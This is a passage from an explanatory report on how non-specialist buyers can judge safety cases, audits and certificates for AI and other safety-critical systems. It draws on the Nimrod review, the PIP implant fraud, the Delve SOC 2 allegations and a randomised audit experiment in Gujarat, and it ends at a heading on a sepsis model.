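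These reviewers weren't specialists in air traffic or nuclear waste. Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without such expertise could analyse, and judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe. Some of the errors they found are easy to understand. In the second case, the argument was that European airspace would be safe because each region was safe, but it left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions. In the first case, four statements were given as support for a claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the training.

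People can find faulty reasoning without knowing the technology, at least if they know what common fallacies look like. They would be less likely to notice a missing hazard, such as chlorine by-products. A plant engineer and a careful outsider with some training in logic could each find flaws the other would miss. This kind of reading is slow, and Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that it requires expensive expertise.

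Practitioners describe similar strengths and weaknesses. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people who write, assess or research safety cases. Four said the diagrams were easy to understand, and an assessor at an American certifying agency said they gave a good overview. But the group rated navigating large cases as the most serious challenge. Some also worried that manufacturers have so much freedom in writing a case that they could overlook or leave out a hazard. All nine had at least six years' experience in the field, so a newcomer might find even small diagrams difficult.

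Even experts disagree about what part of the notation means. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, shows that a context box has several possible readings. In the chlorine case, the context includes "version 3.2, as described in the design document". This could mean any of the following:

- The supplier has checked that the installed controller matches the design document.
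- Version 3.2 is the product that the case is about.
- The reader can find more details in the design document.

Suppose the engineer discovers that the works has version 3.3. On the first reading, the supplier has made a false statement, and the main claim loses its support. On the second, the supplier's statements may all be true, but of a different product. On the third, it isn't clear what follows. A reader who assumes the first meaning might believe the supplier has checked something nobody has checked. Graydon was writing about the original GSN standard, which the working group has since revised twice. An operator can avoid the problem by asking the supplier who checked each item of context, and how.

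### How the Nimrod safety case passed

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, and had little to do with fallacies or notation. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary (in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*) concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

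The fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a very hot air pipe in the same compartment. Engineers had created this danger through three design decisions, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. In 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every type of military aircraft, which gave the Ministry of Defence a good opportunity to find the danger before anyone died.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which was BAE's customer, carried out the third and decided what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) says the three organisations produced a large amount of paper stating that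 the aircraft was safe, when it plainly wasn't.

BAE listed the fire risk as Hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. According to the Review's summary, BAE gave its customer the misleading impression at meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable".

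The customer had BAE's reports but didn't read them carefully. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and supervised them too little. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Almost everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry was also going through years of cuts and reorganisation, and part of it had a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years.

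It takes an aircraft engineer to estimate how likely a fuel leak is to cause a fire. But a reader needs no engineering knowledge to see that a large share of the hazards are still marked "Open", or to ask why anyone is proposing to sign. The danger itself was also easy to understand once someone had described it. Army Technology reports that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". (This was after the accident, of course, when everyone knew where to look.)

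Haddon-Cave criticised the project team for failing to act as an "intelligent customer", an organisation able to specify, understand and challenge technical work that it buys from others. He also found that the team had not done enough to involve the people who operated the aircraft in BAE's work. The Nimrod fleet had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s, so maintenance crews could plausibly have questioned some of BAE's assumptions. A water company that lets its supplier write a hazard list without talking to the night shift takes a similar risk.

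### Looking for safety or looking for danger

The people who worked on the Nimrod safety case set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and mostly searched old design documents for support. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave called this an "archaeological" exercise, and contrasts it with looking for gaps in safety.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what we already believe and to give it too much weight. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect reasons to think so. If the same person had to show how the system could kill someone, they might find very different evidence.

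Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues at York, where much of the theory of safety cases originated, replied to this and other criticisms in *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020). They reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that every approach to safety costs money and has weaknesses, so critics should compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed rules that every manufacturer must follow.

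That comparison is difficult because the evidence is poor. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little beyond interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. They list obstacles to better research, including a lack of control studies and the small number of safety cases that companies publish. No study in this section measured how often plant engineers or clinicians notice a planted flaw in a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues came closest, but their two readers were researchers who knew about fallacies, and nobody knew in advance how many fallacies there were to find.

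Rushby, who supports safety cases, sees two main problems in evaluating them, which are confirmation bias and deciding how much a doubt about one step should reduce confidence in the whole. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, indirectly answers the first by suggesting that struggling to write a good case can be valuable because it forces people to understand the system, and that searching for reasons the case might be wrong builds more understanding. This is a reasonable defence of cases whose writers do search for problems, but it wouldn't have helped the Nimrod team, who treated the work as a formality.

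Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". A new name probably wouldn't change much by itself, but an operator can apply the same idea when it assigns a member of staff to read a safety case. It could ask that person to find the three most likely ways for the system to cause harm, instead of asking whether the document is convincing. This costs no more, and it gives the reader a reason to report bad news.

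### When the hospital writes its own case

The NHS standard DCB0160 requires a hospital to write its own safety case and have a clinical safety officer approve it. This makes it harder for the hospital to leave all the thinking about safety to its supplier, as the Nimrod team did.

According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standards require the hospital to keep a hazard log that lists each hazard, the measures that control it, and the evidence that those measures work. The hospital's safety case must show that the remaining risks are acceptable. After the system goes live, the hospital must monitor it and manage any incidents.

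An invented entry in the log for the emergency department's triage tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A seriously ill patient stays in the waiting room because the tool gave them a low score |
| Possible cause | The nurse hadn't yet measured the patient's blood pressure |
| Control | The tool shows no score until the nurse has entered every vital sign |
| Evidence | The hospital checked 200 visits, and no scores appeared early |
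| Remaining risk | The tool may still give a low score to a patient with unusual symptoms |

A senior nurse could write most of this better than the developer, because the nurse knows when staff skip a measurement and what happens in the waiting room on a busy night. The last row will be harder for the nurse, because it requires knowing how often the tool misses such patients and whether that rate will stay the same.

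The standards offer little help there. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that they were written for software that always gives the same output for the same input and that engineers can test thoroughly before release. They don't specify how a hospital should show that it can interpret an AI model's output, or that the model hasn't become less accurate over time. A hospital could therefore record every reported incident, as DCB0160 requires, without measuring whether the tool misses more patients than it did a year ago.

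Gigiu proposes adding new kinds of evidence to the existing documents. For example, the hazard log could include a chart of the measurements that most influence the model's scores. A clinician who saw that the tool relied heavily on the time of arrival might suspect that it had learned about staffing patterns instead of illness. But the clinician would need a specialist to confirm that the chart described the model accurately. The proposal is conceptual, and Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated sepsis warning system. He doesn't measure how many hospitals follow the current standards, so the requirement to write a safety case is weak evidence of how many good ones exist.

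Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that when an AI product depends on another company's model, that company may update the model without the product's owner having any control over it. A clinical safety officer could then approve a careful safety case for a tool that changes the following week. They also note that developers often argue that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, because no reliable set of correct answers exists. Clinicians can judge part of that argument well because they know whether the system is being compared with an experienced triage nurse or with a trainee having a difficult shift.

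Hospital staff may also be too ready to trust a tool. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-controlled infusion pump. Some participants assumed that if a technology was in use, it must be safe. One patient thought people would accept a new technology because they trusted the NHS. This is sensible for a patient, who can't investigate every machine, but only if someone in the hospital has investigated it. A clinical safety officer who trusts the manufacturer in the same way repeats the "safe anyway" reasoning that failed on the Nimrod.

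### Writing the doubts into the document

A reader will find flaws much more easily if the author has to list the possible ones. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, makes this list part of the safety case. Those who write the case and their critics look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. The 2021 edition of the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) standard also added a way to show such challenges in the diagram of the argument.

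Here is how the three flaws in the chlorine case might look as defeaters:

| Defeater | Supplier's answer | Who can judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list doesn't include by-products | We will add a limit on the dose when organic matter is high | Plant engineer |
| The trial took place at a groundwater works | The controller adapts to any source of water | Specialist, or a trial at this works |
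| The alarm test used the model's own predictions to decide which readings were false | We will repeat the test using your maintenance records | Plant engineer and specialist |

The plant engineer would probably never have found the circular test alone, but can easily understand it here and see that the supplier hasn't fixed it yet. A specialist could find flaws like this and describe them in plain language, and the operator could then decide whether the supplier's answers are good enough.

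Suppliers are unlikely to find all the defeaters in their own products. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an advanced AI model couldn't meaningfully help cyber attackers. They recommend bringing in outside critics whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

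A list of defeaters can also include too much. Graydon reproduces part of a published example about an insulin pump, in which one branch deals with the possibility that a fault in the word processor corrupted the design document. Another deals with patients altering the pump, and partly dismisses the idea because people generally consider these patients responsible. A diabetes nurse might have a lot to say about that second answer, but could easily lose interest after reading about the word processor. Bloomfield warns that almost anything could be a defeater, so someone has to judge which ones matter. (When he asked two AI models for defeaters to a real project, they missed the one he considered most important.)

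Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing defeaters by how likely each one is to be correct, how much it would weaken the main claim, whether it would break the logic of the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. An operator can more simply start with any defeater that could lead to serious harm and that the supplier hasn't answered.

Barrett and colleagues also show why a reader should be cautious about a long argument even if every step seems convincing. They examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each part. A reader who is 95% confident in each part should be only about 70% confident in the whole (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). To be 95% confident in the whole, the reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Confidence in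 the claim could be higher if the author had several separate lines of evidence for it, since one could fail without invalidating the others.

Most people who approve AI systems will never read a full safety case, so they need a good summary. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives the level of confidence visually instead of describing it in text. Haddon-Cave wanted cases to be succinct, accessible and easy to understand, with as few documents as possible. For the chlorine controller, one page could list the main claim, where each test took place, how many hazards are still open, and which defeaters the supplier hasn't answered. A similar page for the Nimrod would have shown the project team that 40% of the hazards were open.

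However, the person who writes a summary can mislead its readers, and BAE had a reason to hide that figure. The operator should therefore choose the headings and have its own staff check the numbers against the full case. A summary also can't include hazards that nobody has thought of, so the plant engineer still needs to list hazards independently.

The operator can also require a signed statement from whoever approves the system. A signature alone means very little, since QinetiQ signed off reports it hadn't read. It would mean more if the signatory had to name the documents they had read, explain in their own words why they accepted the main claim, and list any remaining doubts. For the chlorine controller, the plant engineer might write: "I have read the trial report. It covers groundwater only, so I approve the controller for a supervised trial on river water, but not for unsupervised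 use."

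## What does a certificate tell a buyer who cannot inspect the work behind it?

Few buyers have time to read a safety case as closely as the plant engineer did. If the supplier sends a certificate instead, the engineer gets a logo, the number of a standard and a date, and must rely on an examiner the water company has never met. The certificate's value depends on what the examiner looked at and what the examiner stood to lose by being too lenient.

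### Why sellers pay for an examination

Buyers can't judge the quality of some goods even after using them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these "credence goods" in 1973. Car repairs are the usual example, because a driver whose car now runs can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still fine. By contrast, shoppers can judge the colour of a chair before they pay, and the food in a restaurant once they have eaten it.

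The hospital's triage tool is partly a credence good. If the tool gives a low score to a patient who later collapses, the staff will find out. But every tool misses some patients, and one collapse doesn't show whether this tool misses more than it should.

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones won't pay extra for good ones. The maker of a good product therefore has a reason to hire an examiner whom buyers trust. But the maker of a bad product wants the same certificate, and both makers can choose which examiner to hire, so a strict examiner will lose customers to a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this conflict of interest in markets from financial accounting to food safety, where the auditor usually works for the firm it examines.

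A certifier also has a reputation to protect, since nobody will pay for a certificate that buyers don't trust. The risk to its reputation is an effective check if buyers soon discover bad products. With a credence good, they may take years to find out, or never find out, and the certifier collects fees in the meantime.

Research on credit ratings suggests that the conflict affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that even auditors who mean to be honest can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

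### What the examiner looked at

A certifier could test a particular version of the triage tool itself by running it on a set of cases and comparing its error rates with a standard. A product certificate is based on this kind of test, and it comes closest to what the clinical safety officer wants to know.

A certifier could instead examine how the developer manages its work, for example by checking that it has a written procedure for testing each new version and that staff follow it. A developer can pass this check with a poor tool. If the procedure requires the developer to measure and record the tool's accuracy, the developer has followed it even if the recorded accuracy is very low.

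A third kind of certificate covers a whole organisation, such as a hospital that uses AI. The examiner looks at the organisation's committees, training and list of tools. Another hospital considering buying one of those tools learns very little about it from the certificate.

Buyers often treat a management certificate as evidence about the product because they assume that careful companies make better products. That assumption is reasonable. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* accepts the premise that good processes lead to better systems, but acknowledges that testing it rigorously would take long studies across many fields. The paper recommends examining both the process and the results, because each provides only part of the evidence.

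A lay reader can usually tell whether a certificate covers a product or a management process by checking what it names. A certificate for "Triage tool, version 3.2" covers a product. One for "the design and development of clinical software at the Leeds office" covers a management process, and it doesn't apply to the Manchester office.

### The implants that nobody opened

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made breast implants. European law required it to have a certifier, called a notified body, approve its quality system and design documents. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for the purpose. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after surgeons had reported ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women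 around the world had PIP implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined.

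The court ruled that the law in force at the time imposed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also ruled that national law determined when a patient could claim damages from a notified body that failed in these duties.

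Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held in another case that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

A patient or surgeon could not have detected the fraud from the certificate, because the certificate was genuine. They could have learned that the certifier had approved a quality system and a design. They could also have asked whether anybody had ever cut open an implant from the factory, and the certifier, answering honestly, would have said no.

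The most useful check needed no knowledge of silicone. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs about 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved kind, it must have filled the other implants with something else. A bookkeeper could do this check in an afternoon, but only with access to the company's books. European law now requires notified bodies for medical devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples.

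Substitution is even easier with an AI product, because the developer can replace the model inside it without changing anything the user sees. A certificate for the developer's quality system wouldn't reveal the replacement, but comparing digital fingerprints of the files would.

### 494 security reports

PIP deceived its certifier. In the Delve affair, the allegation is that hardly anyone did the certifying.

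Many American buyers ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data. The more demanding version, Type II, also requires the accountants to test whether the security measures worked over a period of months. A hospital planning to send patient data to a cloud-based triage tool would probably ask for one. A SOC 2 report is technically an opinion, not a certificate, but many buyers treat it as a pass.

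Delve sold software that promised to get companies through this process in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company of producing fake compliance (DeepDelver, 2026). The writer worked for one of Delve's clients and had compared notes with others after a spreadsheet linking to hundreds of draft reports became public.

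The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about software that scans devices. Auditors use standard wording, so this isn't damning by itself, but the findings in the reports are stronger evidence. All 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions, down to a missing word in the phrase "because there no security incidents". In every one, the auditor reported no significant change to the company's key staff, and couldn't test how it deleted departing customers' data because no customer had left. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems.

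DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions itself, gave clients invented evidence such as board meeting minutes, and relied on accounting firms that signed without checking. Delve denies this. In a reply dated to 20 March by bsykes in *The Delve Scandal*, the company called itself an automation platform and said that its templates were standard in the industry and its pre-filled evidence was only a starting point. Delve also said that reports come "solely" from "independent, licensed auditors, not Delve", according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. Delve's founders said that a malicious actor had bought its product under false pretences and taken internal data. They apologised to customers for the inconvenience and offered free new audits.

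Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it in April. Later that spring, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued an alert to the accountants who review other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests don't meet professional standards. The AICPA also planned to expand its oversight of these reviews from 1 June, according to CertPro, a compliance firm. ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reports that one lawsuit over a data breach at the recruiting company Mercor names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified another company involved. Being named in a lawsuit doesn't establish that Delve did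 anything wrong.

### What a lay reader could have noticed

A nurse manager with one of these reports could have found some problems without knowing anything about computer security. Each Type II report listed cybersecurity insurance among the measures to test, but the conclusion beside it was about security incidents and didn't mention whether the company had insurance. In one report, according to DeepDelver, the supplier said the examination covered five areas, including privacy, but the auditor had tested only security. A reader could have found this discrepancy by comparing the introduction with the headings in the list of tests.

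The manager could also have called the supplier and asked whether it had lost any customers or replaced any senior staff during the period. If a sales representative had mentioned the new head of engineering, that would have contradicted the report.

Accountants suggest other signs a buyer can check. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026), advice from an accounting firm, recommends looking up an unfamiliar auditor's professional standing and peer review results. It also says a perfect report is a reason for concern, because most organisations have some exceptions. Unnecessary or outdated passages can mean the auditor relied too heavily on a template. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns about vendors that promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and notes that the word never appears in SOC 2 examinations.

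Price is another clue, though usually only the supplier sees it. Delve first offered DeepDelver's employer a SOC 2 package for $15,000. When the employer threatened to go elsewhere, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour security test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the security test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for the two audits. A hospital can ask its supplier how much the audit cost and how many days the auditors spent on it.

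All these signs are easy to fake once people know about them. A careful forger would correct the grammar and invent a few minor exceptions. Copying is much harder to hide from someone who holds several reports. A hospital with 20 software suppliers could check two reports from the same auditor for identical findings. The standard descriptions will match in honest reports too, so the reader should compare the test results. If two unrelated companies have word-for-word the same results, a layperson can reasonably ask why.

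### An experiment with pollution auditors

Reducing the number of bad certificates would help even more than noticing them. In a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid would make them more honest.

From 1996, a court order required Gujarat's most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke the licence of any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

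Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and they reported paying about 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the experiment, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system had four parts:

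1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
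4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If each reading had a 20% chance of being back-checked, independently of the others, an auditor who falsified ten readings would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked.

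Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had also placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

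These are the results for all the pollutants together:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance, which made an auditor's report much more informative to someone who had only that report. If auditors never reported a clean factory as dirty, a reading they called compliant had a 66% chance of being compliant under the old system (56/85) and a 92% chance under the new one (62/67). By the earlier arithmetic of acceptance, an auditor's approval multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.5 under the old system and by about 7 under the new one.

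The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, which gave them less reason to lie, so the system didn't work simply by attracting more honest people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system.

Factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the estimate drops to between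 0.11 and 0.14, though they had other evidence that those readings were real.

Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the factories at least once.

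The researchers introduced the parts as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Each part also covers a weakness in the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without back-checks an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

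Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI differs in at least one important way, because two honest examiners may disagree about whether a company manages its AI well, while a second auditor measuring smoke from the same chimney can expect a similar number. Back-checks would work best for certificates that rest on measurements, such as how many critically ill patients a triage tool missed in a fixed set of cases.

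### Certificates for hospitals that use AI

The most prominent new AI certificate in American healthcare covers the hospital. The Joint Commission sets standards for healthcare organisations and inspects them. Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI to reach more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations with guidance and a new certification. The guidance came out that September. According to Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, it isn't binding and covers seven areas, including a governance structure that keeps the hospital's board informed about its AI tools.

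The voluntary certification, Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, followed in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). Lawyers who advise hospitals point out that the programme does not evaluate individual AI products or determine which uses are appropriate (Hooper Lundy & Bookman, 2026), and that it validates no specific tool (Tonoc Bonilla, 2026).

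Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the hospital's list and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it and their risk assessment. The assessor then asked staff whether they followed the tool slavishly, ignored it or didn't know it existed. One emergency nurse said the team treated its output as another data point, like a white blood cell count.

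This is a serious examination of the hospital, similar to an inspection of PIP's factory in which the inspector chose which box to open. An assessor who found that nobody had evaluated a tool before installing it would learn something important. But an assessor who sees a completed evaluation doesn't repeat the test, and the tool might still perform badly.

Outsiders learn much less than the assessor did. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) opens its announcement with a five-point summary, labelled as AI-generated. Patients learn from it that the hospitals evaluate and monitor their AI tools for safety, performance and bias, and that they can ask their care team how AI may support their care. The summary includes no tool names or error rates. A patient might reasonably feel reassured that someone is paying attention, but a clinical safety officer at another hospital, deciding whether to buy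 a triage tool that Hackensack Meridian uses, would do better to ask Hackensack Meridian for its evaluation.

Two other American bodies run similar programmes. URAC, which accredits healthcare organisations, has an AI programme with separate tracks for developers and for organisations that use AI. The American College of Radiology's ARCH-AI programme recognises imaging practices that follow the College's recommendations for choosing, testing and monitoring AI tools. Both programmes are mainly about how an organisation handles AI. A hospital could learn something about its supplier from URAC's developer track, but the track doesn't establish how accurate a particular product is.

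### Certificates for the companies that make it

A supplier in any industry can seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* places it among the frameworks that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. A certificate lets the supplier show buyers evidence of this internal discipline, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for a triage tool or maximum dose for a chlorine controller.

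The buyer should first read the scope on the certificate. A large company can have only its customer-service chatbot team certified and put the certification logo on its home page, where a visitor may think every product is covered.

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach by requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to show before sale that they meet legal requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Its list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage and safety components in water supply, so the Act would affect both buyers in this account if they were in the EU.

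For most systems on that list, the developer assesses the system itself, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The declaration is a legal promise backed by penalties, not a third-party certificate. An outside examiner, called a notified body, becomes involved if the system is also a product that already needs outside approval, such as a higher-risk medical device. It examines the quality system and technical documents, much as TÜV Rheinland did for PIP, though under the stricter rules that followed. The developer chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

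These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, a supplier that advertises its product as "AI Act compliant" is describing its own preparations.

Some hospitals and water companies also use products built on large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI or Google. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement is part of their voluntary commitments to the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January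 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the examiner looks at | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | The hospital | How the hospital governs and uses AI, traced through selected tools | That the hospital is certified |
| URAC | The developer or healthcare organisation | How it manages AI | That it is accredited |
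| American College of Radiology | The imaging practice | How the practice chooses and monitors AI | That the practice is recognised |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company seeking the certificate | How it manages AI within a stated scope | The certificate and its scope |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The developer | No outside examiner | A CE mark, a declaration and usually an entry in a public database |
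| EU AI Act, notified body | The developer | The quality system and technical documents | A CE mark with the notified body's number |
| Auditors of the six AI companies | The companies that hire them | Probably internal controls | Unclear |

### Borrowing from Gujarat

In every row of the table, the organisation being examined pays, but the certificates can still be useful. The Joint Commission sends its own assessor, whom the hospital can't pick, and careless certification would damage its large existing business. Still, an applicant that expects a harsh verdict can avoid a voluntary programme or look for another certifier.

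*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends outside examiners to reduce conflicts of interest, and they probably are more independent than a developer's own staff. But the auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders, with qualifications, licences and a standard report form, and they falsely reported compliance in 29% of their readings. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

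The six AI companies could adopt the same design fairly easily. Each would pay into a common fund, and someone outside the companies would draw each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms. A second firm would repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The lottery would help less than it did in Gujarat if only three or four firms were qualified, because an auditor could expect to be assigned the same company again soon and might still want to please it. The repeat tests would then matter more, but they would require the companies to give a second firm access to secret models, which the companies may resist.

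Buyers could pool their money to hire an examiner themselves. If ten hospitals considering the same triage tool each contributed £5,000, they could choose an examiner, pay it £40,000 whatever it concluded, and spend the other £10,000 on having someone else repeat a sample of its measurements. The supplier would have to cooperate, but it would find it harder to refuse ten customers than one.

A hospital that must rely on the supplier's own certificate can still ask for the full report behind it, the name of the person who did the work, and a list of what that person tested rather than read about. It can also ask whether the examiner has ever refused a certificate. If it never has, it may have had only excellent clients, but the hospital can't learn much from its approval. DeepDelver's colleagues heard that Delve's clients had never failed an audit, and they took it as reassurance.

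## Can an operator test the product instead of judging the paperwork?

A hospital that learns little from a supplier's certificate can test the product on its own patients and count the mistakes. Researchers call this local validation. The hospital needs some statistical help, but it no longer depends on the supplier's choice of patients. The best-known example involves an alert for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills.

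### The first Epic sepsis model

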